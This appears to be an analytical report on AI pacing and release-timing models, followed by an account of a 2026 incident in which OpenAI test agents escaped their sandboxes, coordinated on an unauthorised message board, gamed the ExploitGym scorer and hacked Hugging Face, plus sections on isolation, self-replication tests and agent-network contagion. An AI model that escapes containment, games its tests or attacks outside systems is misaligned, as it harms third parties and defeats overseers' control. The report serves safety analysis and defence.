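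Not all of those competitors have slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also kept releasing models during the autumn, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of such races from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one situation, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will continue. Inspections can help because each would stop if it could confirm that the other had. In another, the leader pauses and the follower uses the opportunity to catch up. Inspections are much less useful then, because the follower wants to continue and will stop only if it becomes more worried about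 a catastrophe.

The September essays and endorsements suggest that the leading US developers are at least partly in the first situation. Altman agreed with Amodei's call within days, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised. Such access matters a lot for a speed limit, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

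The lost revenue may be easier to bear. If Anthropic's next model were to add $1 billion a month to its sales, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion. That is roughly 0.1% of the company's value, which Scripps News reports investors put at $1.3 trillion. The larger risk is that customers move to a competitor and stay there. Amodei acknowledges "costly delays", and he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos between February and June.

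Anthropic's shares, which had listed at $83 on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement to close at $106.45. This is weak evidence that shareholders approve of waiting, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier. Shareholders might react very differently to a delay of six months, or to one during which a competitor took Anthropic's largest customers.

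As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh its mission against profit, so shareholders would probably find it hard to win a lawsuit over a delay. But they can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for computing and to pay staff in shares. Some of the current measures also benefit investors, particularly those that protect the weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. Restraint without a commercial benefit will be harder to sustain.

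Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to require a pause in development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes the current delays less secure, because Anthropic chose them and can end them. Still, the company has since delayed training and releases without a rule requiring it to.

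OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar exception, which allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

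Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi asks how the company would find that out, and whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would support such a pause, the disagreement is mainly about how to get competitors to join, but if not, it is about how dangerous the technology is, which coordination would not resolve.

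Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic must next decide in January whether to start pretraining or extend the delay. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, because investors had bought their shares expecting a delay of little more than a month.

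## How long to wait: two models of release timing

Whether Anthropic should extend its six-week delay in January depends on how much safer another month of preparation would make the next model, and how much the public would lose by waiting. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate when such a delay should end. Their answers range from launching a dangerous technology immediately to phasing it in over decades, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people could gain and lose.

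### The value of one more month

A developer should keep waiting as long as the expected harm prevented by another month of preparation is greater than the benefit postponed. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would cause. The first months of preparation usually prevent the most harm, because people fix the easiest problems first.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a release brings benefits worth 1 a month, that a disaster would cost 500, and that after $t$ months of preparation its probability is

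$$0.02\,e^{-t/3}.$$

An immediate release has an expected harm of $500 \times 0.02 = 10$. One month of preparation reduces this to about 7.2, so it prevents 2.8 of harm. The second month prevents 2.0, the third 1.5, the fourth 1.04 and the fifth only 0.75. Each month of waiting also loses 1 in benefit, so a developer that can only wait in whole months should release after the fourth.

To find the exact moment, add the lost benefit to the remaining expected harm:

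$$C(t) = t + 10\,e^{-t/3}.$$

This total is lowest when waiting slightly longer costs exactly as much as it prevents:

$$1 = \frac{10}{3}\,e^{-t/3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 3\ln\frac{10}{3} \approx 3.6.$$

By then the probability of disaster has dropped from 2% to 0.6%, and the total cost from 10 to 6.6. Waiting a full year would cost 12.2, more than releasing on the first day.

The 3 in the exponent sets how quickly preparation reduces the risk. If the risk takes $\tau$ months to fall to about 37% of its starting level, the best wait is $\tau\ln(10/\tau)$ months, or zero if $\tau$ is 10 or more.

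| $\tau$ (months) | Best wait (months) | Risk at release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.2% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.6% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.2% | 9.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.0% | 10.0 |

As preparation gets slower, the best wait first lengthens slightly, to at most 3.7 months, and then shortens because each month of preparation achieves too little to justify the delay. When preparation slows to 12 months, the developer should release immediately, even though an immediate release is just as dangerous as when preparation is faster. The rule also assumes that the developer will eventually release. If the remaining expected harm is greater than the total benefit the release could ever bring, the developer shouldn't release at all.

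### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning before everyone switches

The illustration treats release as a single event with a known risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, drop both assumptions. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. A disaster causes damage in every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning.

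A planner who counts all the damage should switch a sector when the extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is

$$\mu\lambda\eta \times (\text{value lost if the sector is stuck}),$$

where $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it arrives if it is, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's numerical example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and $\eta$ is one half. By Bayes' rule, $\mu$ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

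Every year without a disaster is therefore evidence of safety, even if few sectors have switched. If every sector switched on the first day and a disaster followed, half of them would be unable to switch back. The planner avoids this by starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adding others as $\mu$ falls, slowly at first and faster later.

Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. Suppose a sector is stuck with a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology's productivity at rate $g$. If the planner discounts the future at rate $\rho$, the loss has a present value of $1/(\rho-g)$. With $\rho$ at 4%, that is about 71 if productivity grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. A short delay also matters less with faster growth, because more of the technology's total value lies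 far in the future. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one.

The example depends heavily on the discount rate. Growth of 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate that permanent damage becomes enormous. With a 5% discount rate and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so the order reverses. Acemoglu and Lensman prove only that faster growth reduces adoption after some date, and only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

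The model covers decades of use across a whole economy, so its 40-year figure is not an estimate of how long to delay releasing a chatbot. But the model does support widening access in steps, starting where mistakes do the least damage and are easiest to reverse.

### Bostrom: the deaths that waiting allows

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion by counting the deaths that AI might prevent. He is a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, but here he considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and most disease. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

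His simplest calculation gives people 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it.

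Bostrom then adds the option to wait. The yearly chance of dying is $m_0 = 1/40$ before a successful launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after it. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety work advances. The best wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or zero if this is negative. It is the rule from the illustration, counted in lives. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the year's deaths lower the chance of living to enjoy a success.

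The table shows the result for a starting risk of 20%. The middle column has Bostrom's own figures. The right-hand column has the figures the same formula gives if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if people then live 1,400 years | If they live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
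| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 1 year |

As in the illustration, the wait is longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. The table shows how much the case for hurrying depends on extreme life extension. When safety work is moderately slow, assuming 60 years instead of 1,400 lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years.

Other assumptions can reverse the answer. With a 50% risk that safety work cannot reduce, launching immediately is best in the basic model. Adding a 3% discount rate makes it best never to launch, because discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. Cheap anti-ageing medicine from another source would favour a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

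The model also overstates deaths during a short wait because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Although the constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, with a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers that risk by 2 percentage points, while deaths during the year offset only about 0.6 points of the gain. A wait much longer than eight months would then make sense.

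Counting future generations would change the result most. Extinction would prevent all later lives, while a delay postpones the benefits by a few years. In 2003 Bostrom showed that, on this view, even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for leaving out future people and ignoring what people alive today want. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the comments below the paper, Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim his perspective is right overall, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. Studying one part of a moral problem at a time is reasonable, but the result is then not enough to decide when to launch.

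His most useful idea for developers is probably that they should pause between training and deployment. He assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and he would often speed up development beforehand to get to the finished system sooner. He chose these rates rather than measuring them. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's six-week delay before training achieves less than a six-week pause between training and deployment would.

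### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the illustration, the best wait is zero if the starting risk is 0.2%, 3.6 months if it is 2%, and 10.5 months if it is 20%. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of a new frontier model precisely enough to choose among these waits.

Underestimating the risk does far more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a developer waits 3.6 months because it believes the risk is 2%. If the true risk is 20%, the total loss is 33.6, compared with 13.5 for the best wait. If the true risk is 0.2%, the loss is 3.9, compared with 1. A developer that considered all three values equally likely should use their average, 7.4%, and wait about 7.5 months. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

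A developer can also decide when to launch based on evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model. A system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even such weak tests help a little. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

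Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar rule for regulators. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and restricted trials, then uses the trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments, which is meant to work however a developer learns about the risks. Setting such a limit takes less information than calculating a release date, which is an advantage when the probabilities are mostly guesses.

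### When a rival may release first

Neither model includes a competitor that can release the same technology first. Suppose that, in the illustration, a rival will release an equally dangerous system after two months. Waiting longer than that prevents no harm, because the public already faces the risk, so the best wait falls from 3.6 months to two. Waiting the two months is still worthwhile if the preparation protects people against both systems, since it lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to about 1%. The developer may lose customers to the rival, but that is mostly a private loss, because the customers still get a system.

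The rival may also be willing to take greater risks. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a new technology too early when they bear only part of the damage it causes. In their model, a tax equal to the expected damage that each company ignores would correct this, but a foreign competitor wouldn't pay it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) A less careful rival could therefore release its system first even if it agreed with everyone else about the probabilities.

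Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. The lead may be only a few months, but a developer might manage a three-month pause alone. With his rates, pausing for three months after the system is finished would cut the risk by about 26%, more than half of the 48% reduction from a pause of nearly 16 months.

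A longer pause needs the agreement of competitors or governments, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. He also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

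### Using the time

In all of these calculations, the risk falls because somebody prepares. If nobody does, waiting adds to the loss and has no benefit. In the illustration, the best plan has a total loss of 6.6 when preparation starts immediately, and each month before preparation starts adds 1. If it starts more than 3.4 months late, the total exceeds 10, and the developer would have done better to release on the first day.

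Some of this work concerns the model itself, such as better training, filters and tests. Bernardi and colleagues focus on changes outside the model that reduce the harm from abilities already spreading, which they call societal adaptation. They group these measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments could cooperate to prosecute attackers, operators could repair flaws in their software, and hospitals could install backup power.

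Adaptation also helps with the problem of rivals releasing first. A hospital with backup power is safer whichever company's model attackers use, while a developer's filters protect people only from misuse of its own service. If a rival does release first, two months of work on those filters may lose most of its value, but two months of adaptation does not.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society more time to adapt. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. Outsiders can't do much of this if they don't know what an unreleased model can do. Knowledge alone isn't enough, though. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. During the head start that defenders got with Mythos Preview, maintainers learned exactly what to repair,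 but many projects had too few people to do it.

People also discover some risks only by using an AI system. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that society learns equally fast however many sectors have switched to the new technology, but they acknowledge that it might learn more from early use. If so, a small early release can be better than a longer wait, as long as the developer can still withdraw the system.

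A developer could make a delay more useful by announcing at the start which preparations it is waiting for, who will do them and how it will measure progress. It could then release early if the work finished ahead of schedule. If a month passed with no measurable progress, it would have little reason to wait another month unless it first changed how the work was done.

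## Isolating AI agents: the Hugging Face break-in

Developers need to test a model somewhere it can't harm anyone before they release it. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when agents in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block customers' dangerous requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

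### The message board

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no access to the internet or to the other agents, but the isolation failed. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used an unauthorised message board. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

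Most of the agents on the board were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and many worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. The attack gained the agents nothing. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it.

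Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over the same concern but took part after a different agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. Separating agents therefore prevents one from talking another out of its caution, as well as keeping information from spreading.

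### How the companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a timeline that the blogger Dubach summarises. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was.

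OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company discovered its role by accident. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led staff to investigate, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

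Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to act earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team repaired a service that agents had overloaded, but the people in charge didn't know about the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The company also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

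### The damage

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They changed a private code repository, although the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also used an account and a computing environment belonging to customers of two other companies. They gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, but OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products.

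Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The damage was therefore small compared with the access the agents had gained. An attacker who wanted to cause harm could probably have done much more with that access.

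### Misconfigured tests and deliberate circumvention

Three other developers disclosed break-ins during tests over the next two months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them:

- On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August Meta announced that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular.
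- On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

None of the incidents had significant consequences by the end of November, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Anthropic and Meta blamed misconfigured tests, in which the people running the test leave open a connection they meant to close and the model uses it. In OpenAI's case, the barriers were in place and the agents worked to get past them. Developers can prevent misconfigured tests by checking each test environment before they start. To prevent agents from getting past barriers, they need barriers that hold against a skilled attacker and models that are less inclined to attack those barriers.

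An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it broke in. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later retreated from this claim, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A model might reasonably assume that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. But if it continued after seeing signs that the target was real, the misconfiguration would be only part of the explanation.

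Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000 overall. But a model could only reach a real company in runs with an open connection. If only 1,000 runs had one, the rate among those would be one in 333.

### Air gaps and lists of permitted destinations

Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that a test like OpenAI's belongs in an environment that is completely air-gapped from the internet. The model normally runs on different machines from the sandbox, so both have to be inside that environment, along with any software and reference material the agent needs. Staff have to bring in updates by hand and check whatever they take out. An air gap is practical for a hacking test, since the target can be inside too, but it rules out most commercial uses because the agent can't work on a customer's files or email without access to them.

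A less strict option is a list of permitted destinations, which lets an agent contact a few approved services and blocks everything else. A programming agent might have access to a software library and the project's own code. Somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent gets stuck whenever it needs a site that nobody anticipated. A longer list makes the agent more useful but less safe, because each approved service also has to be secure.

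### Separating agents from each other

Separating agents prevents them from pooling what they learn. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way to cheat. If they can't communicate, about 12 will find one and be able to use it, but if they can, the first to find one can share it with all the others.

However, separated agents can't share legitimate discoveries or divide up a large job. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams so that they can do both, and it believes that this training also led agents to look for unauthorised ways to communicate. A developer that sells teams of agents can't stop training them to work together, so it has to teach them when they shouldn't cooperate.

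### Caps on outgoing data

A daily cap on how much data can leave a computer system works best for protecting very large files, and a frontier model's weights are among the largest files a developer has. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, and explained that they make the size of the weights a security advantage.

Stealing two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, if outgoing data were capped at 1 gigabyte a day, and 20 days if the cap were 100 gigabytes. The table also shows how long it would take if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The last column shows how many answers of about 500 words (3 kilobytes) the system could send to users under each cap.

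| Daily cap | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Time after compression | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 2,000 days | 500 days | 330,000 |
| 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 50 days | 3.3 million |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 days | 5 days | 33 million |

A research cluster could probably manage with 1 gigabyte a day, but a popular public service would need far more.

The extra time is useful only if somebody notices the leak. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access on 26 May and the day the company began stopping the tests. In that time, a thief could take 5.4 terabytes under the 100-gigabyte daily cap, more than twice the size of the weights. Under the 1-gigabyte cap, the thief would have less than 3% of the weights.

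A cap does almost nothing to protect small files. Passwords, attack code and commands to a server take up a few kilobytes each, so even the strictest cap in the table probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model, moved its weights to restricted storage and blocked ExploitGym from running. It also paused some training. For later tests, it is restricting outgoing connections to a few approved destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, although some of it can use a service that stores copies of web pages. Other research can get live pages through the same service if staff approve each case. OpenAI has also added systems that detect unusually large outflows of data.

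High-risk code now has to run behind two independent layers of network isolation. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because agents search for weaknesses and both layers may share one.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which seems worthwhile because impossible tasks led so many agents to the message board. But the problem persisted, and another agent got past an internet filter in September.

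Mathur reports that Anthropic built its restricted computing clusters mainly to prevent theft and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Defenses against theft don't necessarily stop an AI agent from getting out, though tight limits on outgoing connections help with both.

Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the number of outside suppliers whose mistakes could expose the clusters. But new code has had less testing than widely used code, and Anthropic would partly rely on Claude to build the barriers around future versions of Claude. People or unrelated tools should probably check that code before Anthropic uses it.

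### What outsiders haven't checked

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders, including to over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment from OpenAI. But they spent only six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the text.

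Their report is therefore good evidence of what happened on the message board, but not of whether OpenAI's new barriers work. Only OpenAI has claimed that monitoring would have caught the agents a day early, and it tested this after it knew what to look for. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

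### Can a model copy itself to other machines?

If a model copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, the developer could no longer switch off every copy. Researchers have tested parts of models' ability to do this, mostly under easy conditions.

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that two open-weight models started separate running copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them access to their own files. The models did not have to steal weights, pay for computers or get past any security.

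AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) broke the problem into more realistic steps. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a secured system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably.

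By December 2025, two leading models were passing more than 60% of AISI's self-replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself without being told to, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

These results probably understate what current models can do. At METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle would have grown about tenfold in the year since AISI's report. The July agents also carried out related steps on real systems, such as taking control of a computing cluster and storing files in an outside account.

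Hardware remains a serious obstacle, since just loading 2 terabytes of weights takes 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models are easier to move and run but less capable.

### Matching access to the task

Strict isolation makes an agent much less useful and can make tests misleading. A model without internet access may fail at an attack it could carry out after reading a manual online, so the test would underestimate the danger. An artificial environment may also help a model recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

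Developers can address much of this by giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises news needs to read websites but not log in to them, and one that repairs a program needs that program's code but not the company's payroll records. A hacking test can include saved manuals and a simulated company to attack, as AISI's tests do. These tests should have the strictest isolation, because they combine a capable model, weak safeguards and an instruction to attack something. OpenAI's test had all three. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests.

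An agent's access needs are harder to predict for a week-long job than for a short one. If the agent makes 20 requests for extra access and a person takes 30 minutes to answer each one, it spends ten hours waiting. People who approve many harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully.

OpenAI's coding product has a second model that reviews actions requiring extra permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In early experiments on records from the July attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. That would make broader access safer, but the actions it missed could still be enough for a break-in, so a reviewer works better alongside isolation than in place of it.

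## Limiting connections between AI agents: network experiments and separate economies

Strict isolation suits an agent that can do its job alone, but many commercial agents have to order parts from a supplier's agent or share a programming job with other agents. Their operators can still limit which agents may exchange messages, to slow the spread of errors, malicious instructions and unwanted behaviour.

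*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), suggested an early version of this. Developers would divide an AI system that performs complex tasks into weaker subsystems with links that are easy to cut, if necessary by unplugging a cable. Wu wanted to slow any single AI's gain of power and give rival systems time to develop. This design also helps contain errors, since an operator who notices a fault in one subsystem can disconnect it before the others act on its output. But agents exchange messages much faster than people can read them, so the operator may notice too late. A permanent limit on links works even if nobody has noticed the fault.

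### The epidemic threshold

An infectious disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The same is true of a malicious instruction that agents pass on. Let $T$ be the chance that an infected agent infects another agent along a link, and $k$ the number of links an agent has. Angle brackets mean an average over all agents. In a large random network, the spread dies out when

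$$T\,\frac{\langle k^2\rangle-\langle k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}<1.$$

The fraction is the average number of further links that a newly infected agent has. An agent with 40 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an agent with four. If the agent with 40 links receives the instruction through one of them, it has 39 others through which to pass it on. Hubs, agents with far more links than most, are therefore more likely to receive the instruction and can pass it to more agents.

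Suppose 90% of agents have four links and 10% have 40. The average number of links is 7.6 and the average squared number of links is 174.4, so a newly infected agent has on average $(174.4-7.6)/7.6\approx 21.9$ further links. The instruction dies out only if $T$ is below about 0.05. The table compares this network with three alternatives.

| Network | Average links | Further links of a newly infected agent | Threshold for $T$ |
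|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of agents with 4 links, 10% with 40 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 0.05 |
| The same number of links, placed at random | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.13 |
| The first network after losing 39% of its links at random | 4.6 | 13.3 | 0.08 |
| The first network with hubs capped at 10 links | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.23 |

Capping the hubs removes as many links as the random cut, but raises the threshold to about 0.23 instead of 0.08. If $T$ is 0.1, a newly infected agent infects 2.2 others in the first network and 0.4 in the capped one.

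Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the case where links are placed at random. The authors are Federal Reserve researchers giving their own views. In their model, an outbreak above the threshold either fizzles out early or reaches a share $S$ of the agents, given by

$$S=1-e^{-RS},$$

where $R$ is the average number of links multiplied by the chance of transmission. With $R=2$, $S$ is about 80%. In a network of 10,000 agents, a large outbreak would therefore reach about 8,000. If the operator split the agents into ten separate groups without reducing the number of links each agent has, an outbreak that started in one group would reach about 800. An attacker who could infect an agent in every group would still reach 8,000, so separation works better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

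*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to agents that trade in financial markets. It points out that making each message ten times less likely to infect its reader achieves nothing if the message also reaches ten times as many agents. In a simulated market where every agent saw every forum post, even the most resistant model passed the threshold once there were more than ten agents. Limiting private messages therefore does little if a public board stays open.

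### Faults that need no messages

Agents can fail together without communicating. Suppose 100 firms each run an agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about one firm has a problem on a typical day. If all the agents run on the same model and the same event triggers the mistake in all of them, nothing happens on most days, but on about one day in 100 every firm has the problem at once.

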